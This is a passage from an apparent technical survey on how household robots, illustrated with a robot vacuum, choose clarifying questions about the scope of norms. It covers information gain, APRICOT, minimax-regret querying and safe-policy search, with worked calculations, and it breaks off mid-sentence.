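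Feature queries can also be misunderstood. The people who needed Simon to repeat its feature queries were not native English speakers, which the researchers think was part of the reason. The researchers report no such trouble with label or demonstration queries. Feature queries may be harder to follow because the listener has to work out which aspect of the situation the robot means. People learning the tasks in the first experiment often showed what they meant, and 59% of their feature queries came with a gesture or an action, such as holding up a green circle while asking whether the top layer had to be green. A robot vacuum could do something similar by driving to the kitchen door before asking about the kitchen.

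Even people who understand a question may overlook the feature it is meant to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, asked 12 people to choose between pairs of simulated movements of a robot arm carrying coffee. When the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance from a laptop, it learned people's preferences better, and they found the questions easier and less work. The vacuum could likewise say, "I'm not sure whether it matters that someone is working. May I vacuum the kitchen now?"

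Drawing attention to one feature also has drawbacks. A resident who concentrates on whether someone is working, for example, might forget that a baby is asleep next door. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one feature left to learn, these focused questions helped at first, but performance declined as more answers came in, because the answers gave no information about how that feature compared with the rest.

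### Turning an answer into a rule

Until recently, a robot could usually handle a qualified answer only if its designers had planned for that qualification. A language model can extract the conditions from an ordinary sentence. In EgoAsk, people answer the robot's questions aloud while they handle their belongings, and GPT-5 turns each reply into a record of whom and what it concerns. Its instructions include these steps:

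1. Decide whether the reply is an answer, unprompted teaching, a correction, a refusal or unclear.
2. Work out which person and object the speaker means, and ask one short question if this is uncertain.
3. Extract what the speaker said together with its conditions, keeping words such as "only", "not" and "today".
4. Compare it with what the system already knows. If the two conflict and the speaker has not made clear that this is a correction, or how far the new statement applies, ask.
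5. Return the information with a paraphrase, which lets the person hear how the system understood them.

Suppose the vacuum followed the same steps and the resident said, "Not today, I've got calls." The model should record that the refusal applies today and that calls are the reason, rather than storing a permanent ban. If the robot had already stored "never in the study" and she said, "You can do the study," the model should detect the conflict so the robot can ask, "Just this once, or from now on?" If she answered a question about scope with "Not now, I'm busy," the model should record that she declined to answer. A system that checked only for yes or no could easily misclassify this reply as a prohibition.

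Hu and colleagues also tell the model not to infer more than the person said. If someone always drinks water from a cup, the robot should not turn that habit into a rule that the cup is only for water. The instructions for writing questions rule out combining several topics in one question, assuming unconfirmed facts or suggesting an unconfirmed answer. By that standard, "Is it because you are working?" is a poor question, because a busy resident may agree just to end the conversation. "Does it matter whether someone is working?" is more neutral but more abstract.

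A language model may not always follow these instructions. The EgoAsk user study examined how burdensome people found different ways of teaching, so it provides little evidence about how accurately the model kept the scope of their answers. Even if the model correctly records "unless I'm on a call", a robot vacuum can't apply that condition if it can't detect calls.

### Broad questions and concrete ones

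Li and colleagues' experiment is the most direct comparison of broad and concrete questions answered by people. GPT-4 questioned each participant for five minutes, using either concrete cases, general yes/no questions or open questions. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions in every setting, although the difference was not always statistically significant, and open questions did particularly well for recommending articles. For email addresses, where the rules had many small exceptions, only concrete cases made the model's predictions significantly better than they were with no information. The topic closest to a norm was when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. All three kinds of question helped there, but the experiment was too small to show a clear advantage over written descriptions.

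Like the email rules, household norms have exceptions that people think of only when they come up. *Towards Better Response Times and Higher-Quality Queries in Interactive Knowledge Base Debugging* (2016), which is about finding errors in collections of logical rules, argues that people have particular trouble spotting faults in rules they wrote themselves. It suggests asking them about simple consequences of the rules instead. The argument plausibly extends to a resident who has just set a rule, though the paper is about software.

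A "no" to a broad question is probably more reliable than a "yes". If the resident is asked "Is that true in every room?", she ought to consider every room before saying yes, and she may not bother, whereas she needs only one exception to say no and has probably just thought of it. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) makes the similar point that people who reject a set of statements can usually name one that is wrong. The vacuum should therefore follow a "no" with "Which room is different?", and check a "yes" against a concrete case before relying on it.

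The robot can also allow for unreliable answers by assuming a higher error rate for broad questions, instead of 5% for every question. Before the vacuum asks whether the problem is that someone is working, the two candidates that mention work have a combined probability of 0.50. A yes raises this to 0.95 if the error rate is 5%, but only to 0.75 if it is 25%. The 25% is an illustration, since none of these studies measured error rates for questions about household norms.

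It is often best to ask one question of each kind. Suppose the robot asks "Does it matter whether someone is working?" and, while someone is working in the kitchen, "May I vacuum the kitchen now?" If the resident answers both correctly, the robot can identify which of the four candidates is the norm. For example, if she answers yes to the first and no to the second, the norm is "never in any room where someone is working". The kitchen question is also useful by itself, because the robot learns from the answer whether to vacuum now, even if it has misunderstood the reason.

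## Choosing the question that tells the robot most

The robot vacuum could ask about any room at any hour, but the resident will probably answer only a question or two before she loses patience, so the robot has to compare questions before it asks any. The usual method is to calculate how uncertain the robot is now and how uncertain it would be after each possible answer, then choose the question that reduces uncertainty most on average.

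### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, the robot takes the probability p of each candidate scope, multiplies it by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, and adds up the results:

H = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all candidates

Entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and one certain candidate has 0. The vacuum's candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which contribute 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, for a total of 1.85 bits. The total is slightly under 2 because the robot assigns some candidates higher probabilities than others.

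The expected information gain of a question q is the average fall in entropy that its answer will bring:

gain(q) = H − the sum of P(a) × H(a) over all answers a

Here P(a) is the probability of answer a, and H(a) is the entropy that remains after it. Suppose the robot asks, "May I vacuum the study when it's empty?" The resident will say yes with probability 0.50. A yes leaves "never in any room where someone is working" at 0.60 and "not in the study while someone is working there" at 0.40, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. A no leaves "never in the study" at 0.80 and "never in any room" at 0.20, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.85 bits, so the question is expected to reduce entropy by 1.85 − 0.85 = 1.00 bit.

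There is a quicker way to get the same number. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, a method for helping language models choose questions, use this equivalent formula:

gain(q) = the entropy of the answer − the average entropy the answer would still have if the robot knew the scope

If the resident always answers correctly, a robot that knew the scope could predict her answer with certainty, so the second term is zero. The gain from a yes/no question is then the entropy of its answer. The robot gains most from the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict, up to a maximum of 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely. So no single yes/no question can remove all of the vacuum's 1.85 bits of uncertainty.

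| Question | Chance that the norm forbids it | Gain if answers are reliable | Gain if 5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May I vacuum the study when it's empty?" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| "May I vacuum the kitchen while someone is working there?" | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| "May I vacuum the kitchen when it's empty?" | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The last column is lower because a resident who makes mistakes is a little unpredictable even to a robot that knows the scope. An error rate of 5% leaves 0.29 bits of entropy in her answer, and the robot subtracts this, so the value for the empty study is 1.00 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

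If the resident answers reliably, the first two questions together identify the scope, because each of the four combinations of answers fits exactly one candidate. The questions' separate gains add up to 1.97 bits, more than the 1.85 bits available, so some of the information they provide must overlap. After the resident answers the first question, the second adds an average of 0.85 bits.

The robot should recalculate the gains after every answer. The question "Does it matter whether someone is working?" divides the four candidates the same way as the question about the empty study, so it also scores 1.00 bit at the start. A robot that chose its first two questions from the initial scores might pick this pair and learn nothing from the second.

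Those two questions have equal gains only if people answer them equally accurately. If people answered the broad one wrongly 25% of the time, the illustrative rate used earlier, its gain would fall to 0.19 bits, less than the gain from asking about the empty kitchen.

The robot also learns less from an ambiguous question. A resident whose norm is "never in any room where someone is working" could answer "Is that true in every room?" either way. If a resident with this norm is equally likely to say yes or no, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but 0.30 bits of that come from the ambiguity, so the robot gains only 0.51 bits.

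Choudhury and colleagues give a more extreme example from the game of 20 Questions, where a player tries to identify a celebrity. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.89 bits in their illustration, but it would be almost as hard to predict for someone who knew who the celebrity was. The answer therefore gives only 0.01 bits of information about the celebrity's identity. When they had language models infer the film tastes of 200 simulated users, choosing questions by the entropy of the answer alone worked no better than letting the model ask questions freely.

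### APRICOT: letting a language model supply the candidates

The formula needs a list of candidates, a list of questions, and a prediction of how someone would answer each question under each candidate. A person can write these out for four rules about a vacuum, but not for every norm in a household. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used language models to produce all three for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The robot learns preferences, not norms, but it starts with a similar problem, because several preferences could explain the two demonstrations it sees of someone putting food away.

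The robot then works through these steps:

1. A language model proposes preferences in plain English until the robot has five that fit both demonstrations. Each starts with a probability of 0.20.
2. A planner decides where the new groceries would go under each preference, and a language model scores every plan against every preference.
3. The robot looks for a plan that is nearly as good as the best alternative, on average across the five preferences. If it finds one, it stops asking and uses that plan.
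4. Otherwise, it turns to a list of 20 yes/no questions, two for each pair of preferences, which a language model has written in advance.
5. For each question, a language model plays a user who holds each of the five preferences in turn. How strongly it leans towards yes or no gives the probability of each answer.
6. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain, updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, and returns to step 3.

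The robot does most of the computation before it asks the first question. With 2024 models, this preparation took nearly ten minutes, and the robot could then choose each question in a few milliseconds. A ten-minute wait is fine when the groceries are still in the bag, but a resident who has just told a vacuum to stop will have gone back to work before it can ask anything.

Wang and colleagues tested APRICOT on 100 computer-generated cases, with a language model playing the user. It found a preference equivalent to the true one in 58% of cases. A method that summarised the demonstrations without asking any questions did so in 35%. Two other methods left the questioning to a language model. The one without a list of candidate preferences succeeded in 39% of cases, and the one with a list in 43%.

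APRICOT also asked the fewest questions, averaging 2.15 per case, which was 72% and 46% fewer than those two methods. Singling out one of five equally likely candidate preferences takes at least 2.4 yes/no questions on average. APRICOT must therefore sometimes have stopped while more than one preference was still possible, which step 3 allows when the same plan suits them all.

In 15 of the 42 failures, a language model answered a question wrongly, either while predicting the user's answers or while playing the user. In 11, the true preference was not among the five candidates. Another eight came from disagreements about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable.

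Asking more questions did not always help. When Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard in step 3, the robot asked more questions but became less accurate on preferences that had exceptions or conditions. They attribute this to the language models' wrong answers, since each extra question could bring another one. Household norms also have exceptions and conditions, so a robot vacuum might do better to stop after two good questions than to ask five.

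The researchers also tested nine computer-generated preferences with a physical robot and a real fridge. They report an average accuracy of 0.56, although their results for each scenario show six correct out of nine, or 0.67. The robot asked no questions in two of the three scenarios it got wrong. It has no reason to ask when all five candidates lead to much the same plan, even if all five are wrong.

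Later systems generate candidates differently. BED-LLM proposes new ones after every answer and discards any that conflict with what the user has already said, so a candidate missing at the start can still be added later. In games of 20 Questions about animals, with a language model also giving the answers, GPT-4o succeeded 93% of the time with this method and 45% when it made up its own questions. When it chose from the same lists of possible questions as BED-LLM but used its own judgement, it succeeded 70% of the time, so calculating which question to ask helped beyond the benefit of having good questions to choose from.

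*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies expected information gain to a robot that helps with tasks such as cooking, and weighs the gain against a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the robot's last question. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a program that always asks the most informative question. The training did not carry over to a type of puzzle that the researchers had left out of it, so a model trained this way on fridges might not ask good questions about vacuuming.

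It is less clear that a robot needs anything this elaborate to learn where a norm applies. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tried a method that took scope into account when choosing questions, and it did not beat asking whenever the robot was unsure.

### Correcting the starting probabilities

Expected information gain depends on the robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with. If the prior is wrong, the robot may waste its first questions on matters that are already settled. Merker and colleagues developed a way to correct the prior before the robot asks anything.

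The robot learns from demonstrations how to carry things, such as a mug of coffee. It scores a movement by measuring features such as the distance from a laptop, multiplying each by a weight, and adding up the results. The weights represent how much the person cares about each feature, and the robot has to estimate them. But people rarely attend to everything when they demonstrate a task. Someone who concentrates on keeping the mug upright may let it pass close to a person's face, and the robot may infer that closeness to people is harmless.

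The robot first sorts the features into three groups. It checks how consistently the demonstrations handled each feature, and a language model picks out features that have nothing to do with the task. The robot then builds what the researchers call an informed prior:

- For features the person taught well, it keeps the estimated weights.
- For features the person neglected, it discards the estimates and treats every weight as equally plausible.
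- For irrelevant features, it sets the weights close to zero.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features. The robot can use the ordinary formula for information gain, which will favour pairs of movements that differ in those features.

In simulations with a computer-generated teacher, the informed prior improved the robot's score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. The informed prior also did better than a method that asked about the neglected features but kept the misleading estimates, so asking about the right features was not enough without also correcting the estimates.

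The researchers also tested the informed prior in the coffee-carrying study described earlier. The study had a 2×2 design, which means that it varied two things independently. The robot used either the standard prior or the informed one, and it either named the neglected feature before asking or did not. Each person tried all four combinations and answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The researchers had six hypotheses:

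| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The informed prior helps the robot learn the right weights | Supported |
| Naming the neglected feature helps the robot learn the right weights | Supported |
| Naming the feature makes questions easier to answer | Supported |
| Naming the feature makes the purpose of the questions clearer | Supported |
| Naming the feature helps people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported |
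| People prefer questions that name the feature | Not supported |

The informed prior and the explanation also strengthened each other. An informed robot asks about movements that differ in the neglected feature, and the explanation directs people's attention to that feature. Of the four combinations, participants ranked the informed prior without an explanation worst on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real preference.

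The researchers made the method's task easier in the study by telling the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected. In the simulations, the robot had to work this out itself. It sometimes put a well-taught feature in the wrong group, discarded a good estimate, and needed several answers to recover. The study's participants also answered according to goals the researchers had given them, so they never had to work out what they themselves wanted.

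The vacuum could correct its prior in a similar way. Suppose it gives "never in the study" a probability of 0.40 mainly because all the complaints came from the study. If the study is also the only room it has cleaned while the resident was at home, those complaints are poor evidence that the room matters. The robot could reset all four candidates to 0.25, which raises its uncertainty to 2 bits. Asking about the empty kitchen, which looked like a poor choice when it would gain only 0.47 bits, would now gain 0.81 bits.

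### Making sure the person can answer

A question that divides the candidates evenly may still confuse the person answering it. The system in *Incremental knowledge acquisition for human-robot collaboration* (Myagmarjav and Sridharan, 2015) ranks questions by information gain, ambiguity and how likely they are to confuse a human. It learns the names of colours, shapes and objects in a picture by asking questions such as "What is the colour of the object below the cross?"

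What they call information gain is not a fall in entropy. It is a rougher measure that combines the share of the objects and the share of each feature that the robot would be able to name after the answer. The system multiplies this by a score for clarity:

clarity = ½ × e^(−(x − 1)/2)

Here x is the number of objects that fit the description in the question. The score is 0.50 if the description fits one object, 0.30 if it fits two and 0.18 if it fits three. "The red object" would therefore score badly in a picture with three red objects. Myagmarjav and Sridharan suggest that "the red object above the bottle" could make clear which one the robot means.

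Each added detail also gives the listener more to take in. The system counts the details in a question as a measure of likely confusion, but uses the count only to break ties. It will therefore choose a question with three details over one with a single detail if the longer question is even slightly more informative.

In 100 randomly generated scenes, a robot that used the information measure alone needed 1.19 times as many questions as one that used the full ranking. A robot that chose at random needed 1.17 times as many, so seeking information gave no benefit when the robot ignored ambiguity. However, the robots questioned a program, not people. The program gave no answer to ambiguous questions and answered all others correctly, so the experiment provides evidence about ambiguity but not about whether people would find the questions confusing.

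Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) put such questions to people in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*. When their robot hears a request like "Bring me a book", it has to find out which book the person means. It calculates the information gain from asking about each visible attribute, such as colour or size, and breaks ties in favour of the attribute people find easiest to use. To find out which attributes are easiest, the researchers showed 1,200 people pictures of objects and then had them rank the attributes from memory. Text and colour generally ranked near the top, while size ranked last for every kind of object.

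Crowdworkers then answered questions about 120 scenes photographed on a university campus. After a single answer, the system identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model wrote the question freely and 73.7% when the model itself chose one attribute to ask about. People also ranked the system's questions as the easiest to answer. But the experiment did not test information gain without the ranking of attributes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from making questions easier.

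These tie-breaks apply only when two questions have equal gains. The vacuum's question about the empty study beats the one about the occupied kitchen by 0.03 bits, so a tie-break would not apply even if the resident could answer the kitchen question at a glance. It would be better to estimate an error rate for each question and include it in the gain. If people answer the kitchen question wrong 5% of the time and the study question wrong 10% of the time, the gain is 0.69 bits for the kitchen question and only 0.53 for the study question.

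Questions that ask people to compare options can become harder to answer as the robot learns. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a robot that seeks only information will choose movements it expects the person to like equally. When its estimate of the person's preferences is nearly right, the person really does like them about equally and has little reason to choose one over another. The person may also see a series of mediocre options even though the robot has almost finished learning.

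### What the score leaves out

Most of these systems are greedy, meaning they choose the question with the largest immediate gain and ignore what its answer would make possible later. This does no harm with the vacuum's four candidates, because the two best questions are enough to identify the right one. It can do harm when a question's value depends on when the robot asks it.

Suppose the robot has narrowed the norm down to "no vacuuming while someone is working" or "no vacuuming while someone is on a call", and gives each a probability of 0.50. It asks permission only for the present moment, because people may misjudge hypothetical cases. The resident is working at her desk on a call, so she would answer no to "May I vacuum now?" under either norm. Her answer to "When does your call finish?" wouldn't show which norm is right either, so a greedy robot, which considers only what the next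 answer would reveal about the norm, would ask neither question. But knowing when the call ends would tell the robot when she will be working without being on a call, and asking "May I vacuum now?" at that point would give it one full bit of information about the norm.

Planning several questions ahead would solve this, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each question and answer. Looking two questions ahead is probably feasible for a small list of candidates.

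Overconfidence is harder to fix because it lowers the score of the questions that would expose it. If the vacuum had started 90% sure of "never in the study", with 4%, 4% and 2% on the other three possibilities, asking about the empty study would gain only 0.40 bits instead of 1.00. A robot that asks only when the gain exceeds some minimum might never ask that question.

A missing candidate, such as the earlier norm about calls, is worse still. The obvious way to test for that norm is to ask, "May I vacuum in here while you're working, as long as you're not on a call?" A yes would show that all four candidates are wrong, but the question scores exactly zero because they all predict a no. The formula also undervalues open questions such as "When does that apply?", because it doesn't count answers that aren't on the robot's list. A robot should therefore ask an open question now and then even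 if the formula ranks it low, particularly after unexpected answers.

Information gain also doesn't measure whether the answer will change what the robot does. If the vacuum can't climb the step into the kitchen, asking whether it may clean there while someone is working could still gain 0.97 bits, but the answer would not directly change where it cleans. APRICOT avoids part of this problem because it stops asking once one plan suits all the likely preferences. Until then, it picks the question that reduces uncertainty most, even if another would improve the plan more.

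*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that answered ambiguous factual queries from simulated users and could first ask what the user meant. One version asked only when the expected improvement in its final answer justified the effort of asking. With GPT-5.4-mini, versions designed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as that version and were about equally accurate. Other methods choose questions by regret, the loss from acting on a wrong guess. A robot using such a method would have no reason to ask about a kitchen it can't enter.

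## Asking only about prohibitions that block the task

A robot can choose its questions based on its current job rather than on what it is unsure about. It treats anything nobody has explicitly permitted as forbidden and looks for a plan that stays within what is permitted. It then asks only about prohibitions that stop it from finishing the job or doing it better.

For the robot vacuum, this means acting as if the widest candidate scope, "never in any room", were true. Suppose it has to clean the kitchen today, and nobody is working there. The robot asks, "May I vacuum the kitchen when it's empty?" This was the least informative of the three questions compared earlier, at 0.47 bits, but it is the only one whose answer could let the robot start.

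Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out this approach in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* for side effects, which are changes a robot makes to its surroundings on the way to a goal, such as dirtying a carpet. They tested it only in simulation, with a program answering the questions, so their results show how well the robot chose its questions but not how people would respond.

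### Which prohibitions matter

The robot plans with a factored Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible states of the world, the robot's actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. "Factored" means that the model describes a state by its features, such as the robot's location, whether a door is open and whether a carpet is clean. The robot knows how its actions change these features, but not which changes the person would mind. It sorts the features into three groups:

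- Free features, which it knows it may change, such as its own location.
- Locked features, which it knows it must not change.
- Unknown features, which it treats as locked until the person says otherwise.

The robot then looks for the highest-reward plan that never reaches a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

In the researchers' example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The robot could also go through an open door, move box 1 or box 2 out of the way, and open door 2. The slowest route goes around the boxes but still requires opening door 2. There is also a box 3 and a door 3. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move any of the boxes, or open door 2 or door 3.

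To find out which of these six features are worth asking about, it imagines different sets of answers and plans for each:

1. If everything is allowed, the best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. If the carpet is off limits, the best plan moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both of these are relevant.
3. If box 1 is off limits too, the best plan moves box 2, which is therefore relevant.
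4. If the carpet and both boxes are off limits, the robot goes around the boxes, which adds nothing new to the list.

Box 3 and door 3 never appear in a best plan, so no answer about them could change what the robot does. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proved that the procedure finds every relevant feature. In the worst case, the number of plans to compute doubles with each relevant feature. But if the best plan already avoids a feature, forbidding that feature leaves the plan unchanged, so the procedure doesn't need to compute it again. In the example, it skips 11 of the 16 combinations of relevant features this way.

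### Choosing what to ask by regret

The 2018 paper describes a robot that already has a safe but slow plan and may interrupt the person once to ask about at most k features. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's slides give a sample question for k = 2: "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" The simulated person replies that the robot may move box 1 but not box 2. A real person might just say "yes", leaving the robot unsure whether it may move both, so two separate questions would be safer.

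Another example on the slides has three carpets, and the robot may ask about two of them. The numbers below could be minutes of delay.

| Route | Carpets it dirties | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Nearly as fast | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 3 | 10 |
| Known to be safe | none | 20 |

The robot asks about carpets 1 and 3, even though the fastest route crosses carpets 1 and 2, because this limits how much it can lose by asking the wrong question. If it asked about carpets 1 and 2, and the person forbade carpet 1 but would have allowed carpet 3, it would have to take a route with a cost of 20. Asking about carpet 3 would have reduced that cost to 10, so the loss is 10. If it asks about carpets 1 and 3, the largest possible loss is 1, which occurs when it misses permission for carpet 2 and takes a route with a cost of 1 instead of 0.

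This largest loss is the question's maximum regret. Write u(q, c) for the value of the best plan the robot can safely follow after asking question q, if c is the set of features the person would allow it to change. Then:

maximum regret of q = the largest value of u(q′, c) − u(q, c), over every other question q′ and every possible c

The minimax-regret question is the one with the smallest maximum regret. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had used the same criterion for robots with uncertain rewards. They preferred it to maximin, which compares choices only by their worst outcomes. With the three carpets, the worst outcome is that the person forbids them all. The robot then incurs a penalty of 20 whatever it asked, so all the questions are equally good under maximin.

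A robot can also calculate regret without estimating how likely each answer is. That helps when the robot has just arrived in a household, but it lets a very unlikely answer determine which question the robot asks.

Comparing every possible question takes too long when there are many features, so the researchers' algorithm, MMRQ-k, builds a pool of features worth considering. It starts with one question and finds the plan the robot would most regret not having asked about. It adds that plan's features to the pool, then repeats this for other questions drawn from the pool, skipping any it can prove are no better than one it has already evaluated. When the pool stops growing, the best question found so far is the best overall.

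Zhang, Durfee and Singh ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. MMRQ-k and exhaustive search both always found a minimax-regret question, but MMRQ-k was much faster when the robot could ask about several carpets. They also compared MMRQ-k with Chain of Adversaries, the best heuristic known at the time, which adds features one plan at a time and never revises earlier choices. In the three-carpet example, the heuristic would start with the fastest route and choose carpets 1 and 2. It was quicker than MMRQ-k and often chose equally good questions when the robot could ask about very few carpets. The gap in question quality was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions did well.

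### Finding any safe plan at all

Often the robot starts without a safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time and stops when it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, so it now needs, for each feature, a probability that the person will give permission.

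Suppose the vacuum has to clean the hall before visitors arrive. It can get there by crossing the study (A), or by pushing open the kitchen door (B) and driving over the kitchen rug (C). It gives A a 0.5 probability of being permitted and B and C 0.8 each, and assumes that the three answers are independent. The kitchen route is more likely to be allowed (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), so it might seem sensible to ask about the kitchen door first.

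| First question | What the robot learns | Probability | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (study) | A permitted | 0.50 | 1 |
| | A forbidden, B forbidden | 0.10 | 2 |
| | A forbidden, B permitted, then C settles it | 0.40 | 3 |
| B (kitchen door) | B and C permitted | 0.64 | 2 |
| | B forbidden, then A settles it | 0.20 | 2 |
| | B permitted, C forbidden, then A settles it | 0.16 | 3 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives an average of 1.90 questions if the robot starts with the study and 2.16 if it starts with the kitchen door. Half the time, the question about the study is enough, but the robot always has to ask another question after the one about the door.

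The robot can compare every order of questions when there are three features, but not when there are many, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh borrowed a concept from linear programming called an irreducible infeasible set. In this setting, it is a group of prohibitions that together make the job impossible, but no longer do so if the person lifts any one of them. The hall has two such groups, {A, B} and {A, C}. The robot has a safe route once it has a permission from every group. It knows that there is no safe route once it has found something forbidden on every route.

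Either way, the robot is trying to cover a collection of sets, and its progress has a property called adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns for decisions made one at a time as answers come in. Asking other questions first never increases the number of sets a question is expected to cover. Earlier mathematical work had shown that, with this property, a robot that always asks the question that makes the most immediate progress needs close to the fewest questions possible. However, that result holds for a robot with a single aim, and this robot doesn't know in advance whether it will end up finding a route or proving that there is none.

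The researchers' simpler rule therefore adds up the expected progress towards both:

score = P(permitted) × share of the blocking groups that contain the feature + P(forbidden) × share of the routes that contain it

The study is in both groups and on one of the two routes, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75. The kitchen door is in one group and on one route, so it scores 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × ½ = 0.50, and the rug also scores 0.50. The rule correctly picks the study.

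The simple rule can also choose the wrong question to ask first. In one of the paper's examples, two routes share a feature that the person will probably permit (0.9), but each also needs another feature that she will probably forbid (0.1). The simple rule starts with the shared feature and asks 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the two unlikely permissions takes only 2.09, because two refusals prove that the job can't be done. A more elaborate rule, which estimates how many questions will remain after each answer, chooses this better order. In the hall example, however, it starts with the kitchen door, for which it estimates 1.62 further questions, against 1.70 for the study. It therefore asks 2.16 questions on average instead of 1.90.

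Zhang, Durfee and Singh simulated both rules on random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both rules came close to the best possible result. The elaborate rule asked slightly fewer questions than the simple one but took slightly longer to compute. Finding the best question exactly took much longer than either, about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Simpler methods, such as pursuing the route most likely to be allowed, generally asked more questions. Some of them did well when nearly everything was permitted or nearly everything was forbidden, because the robot could then concentrate on one of its two aims. Results were similar on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had only five seconds to work out the relevant sets.

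### The price of waiting for permission

Within its model, a robot that works this way never causes a side effect that the person hasn't approved. Shortcuts in choosing questions don't weaken this guarantee, because they affect only what the robot asks, and the final plan must still avoid everything locked or unknown.

But the guarantee covers only the features on the robot's list. A vacuum that tracks carpets, doors and boxes, but not noise, would start without asking beside someone on a call, because no listed feature would change. This would cause the same disturbance that led someone to say "Don't vacuum here". Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that robots often don't know in advance which side effects they might cause.

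They also object that the robot stops work if it can't avoid a side effect. A person might prefer a little dirt on a rug to a job that takes ten times as long, but the robot can't make that trade. Even a small doubt can keep it idle. The vacuum assigns a probability of only 0.10 that cleaning the empty kitchen is forbidden, yet if the resident is out and can't answer, the kitchen stays dirty. Whether such a doubt justifies a question or a delay depends on how bad it would be to break the norm, interrupt the resident or put off the work, which this method doesn't consider.

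A robot that stops should at least be able to explain why. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a planning assistant that helps users ask "Why is the task unsolvable?" and "How can I make the task solvable?" The vacuum could use its blocking groups to answer that it can't reach the hall unless someone lets it through the study or the kitchen.

Anand and Saisubramanian, whose simulated robot learns not to break vases, start from the opposite assumption, that no action is harmful until a person says so. Their robot generalizes from the answers to predict how harmful its actions would be in situations it hasn't asked about, but it may do anything it hasn't yet learned to avoid. Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume instead that an answer about one feature gives no information about the others. If their robot is told to stay out of the study during a call, it learns nothing about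 the kitchen. It also never asks about rules that don't affect its current job, so it may have to ask more questions when it gets a new one.

Computation also limits MMRQ-k. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) tested it on small grid worlds with every feature set to unknown, and it solved none within 30 minutes because it had too many plans to compute. Their method tries to satisfy all the suspected requirements at once and asks only about those that prevent this. It took less than five minutes even on the largest grids and asked 1.4 to 14.3 questions on average, depending on the problem. The answers were again simulated.

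Recent work on software agents, which use AI models to carry out tasks with tools such as email, similarly has the agent plan first and ask afterwards. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends that an agent first look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has. If there is none, it can request a limited extension, offer a reduced result or ask for clarification. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that planning around security rules cut the number of human approvals an agent needed by a factor of up to 1.9. Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the permissions they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

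Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold, to spare people repeated requests. A household robot would have to know those conditions. In the basic version of Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, a feature is either free or locked. If the resident lets the vacuum cross the study because she is about to go out, the robot marks the study as free and may drive through it during her next call. The researchers also consider conditional permissions, such as leaving interior doors open only while the outside doors are shut, or opening a door only if the robot closes it again. These come closer to describing a norm's scope, but each condition adds combinations for the robot to plan for, and somebody has to think of the condition before the robot can ask about it.

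## Deciding whether to ask or to act

If a robot is unlikely to break a norm and nobody would much mind a violation, it may do better to start work and risk an objection than to wait for permission. To choose between acting, asking and holding off, the robot has to measure the benefit of the work, the harm of a violation and the burden of a question on one scale.

Suppose that vacuuming where it is allowed is worth 1 and holding off is worth 0. A violation costs L, and a question costs 0.2 (these numbers are again illustrative). If the norm forbids vacuuming with probability p, the expected values are:

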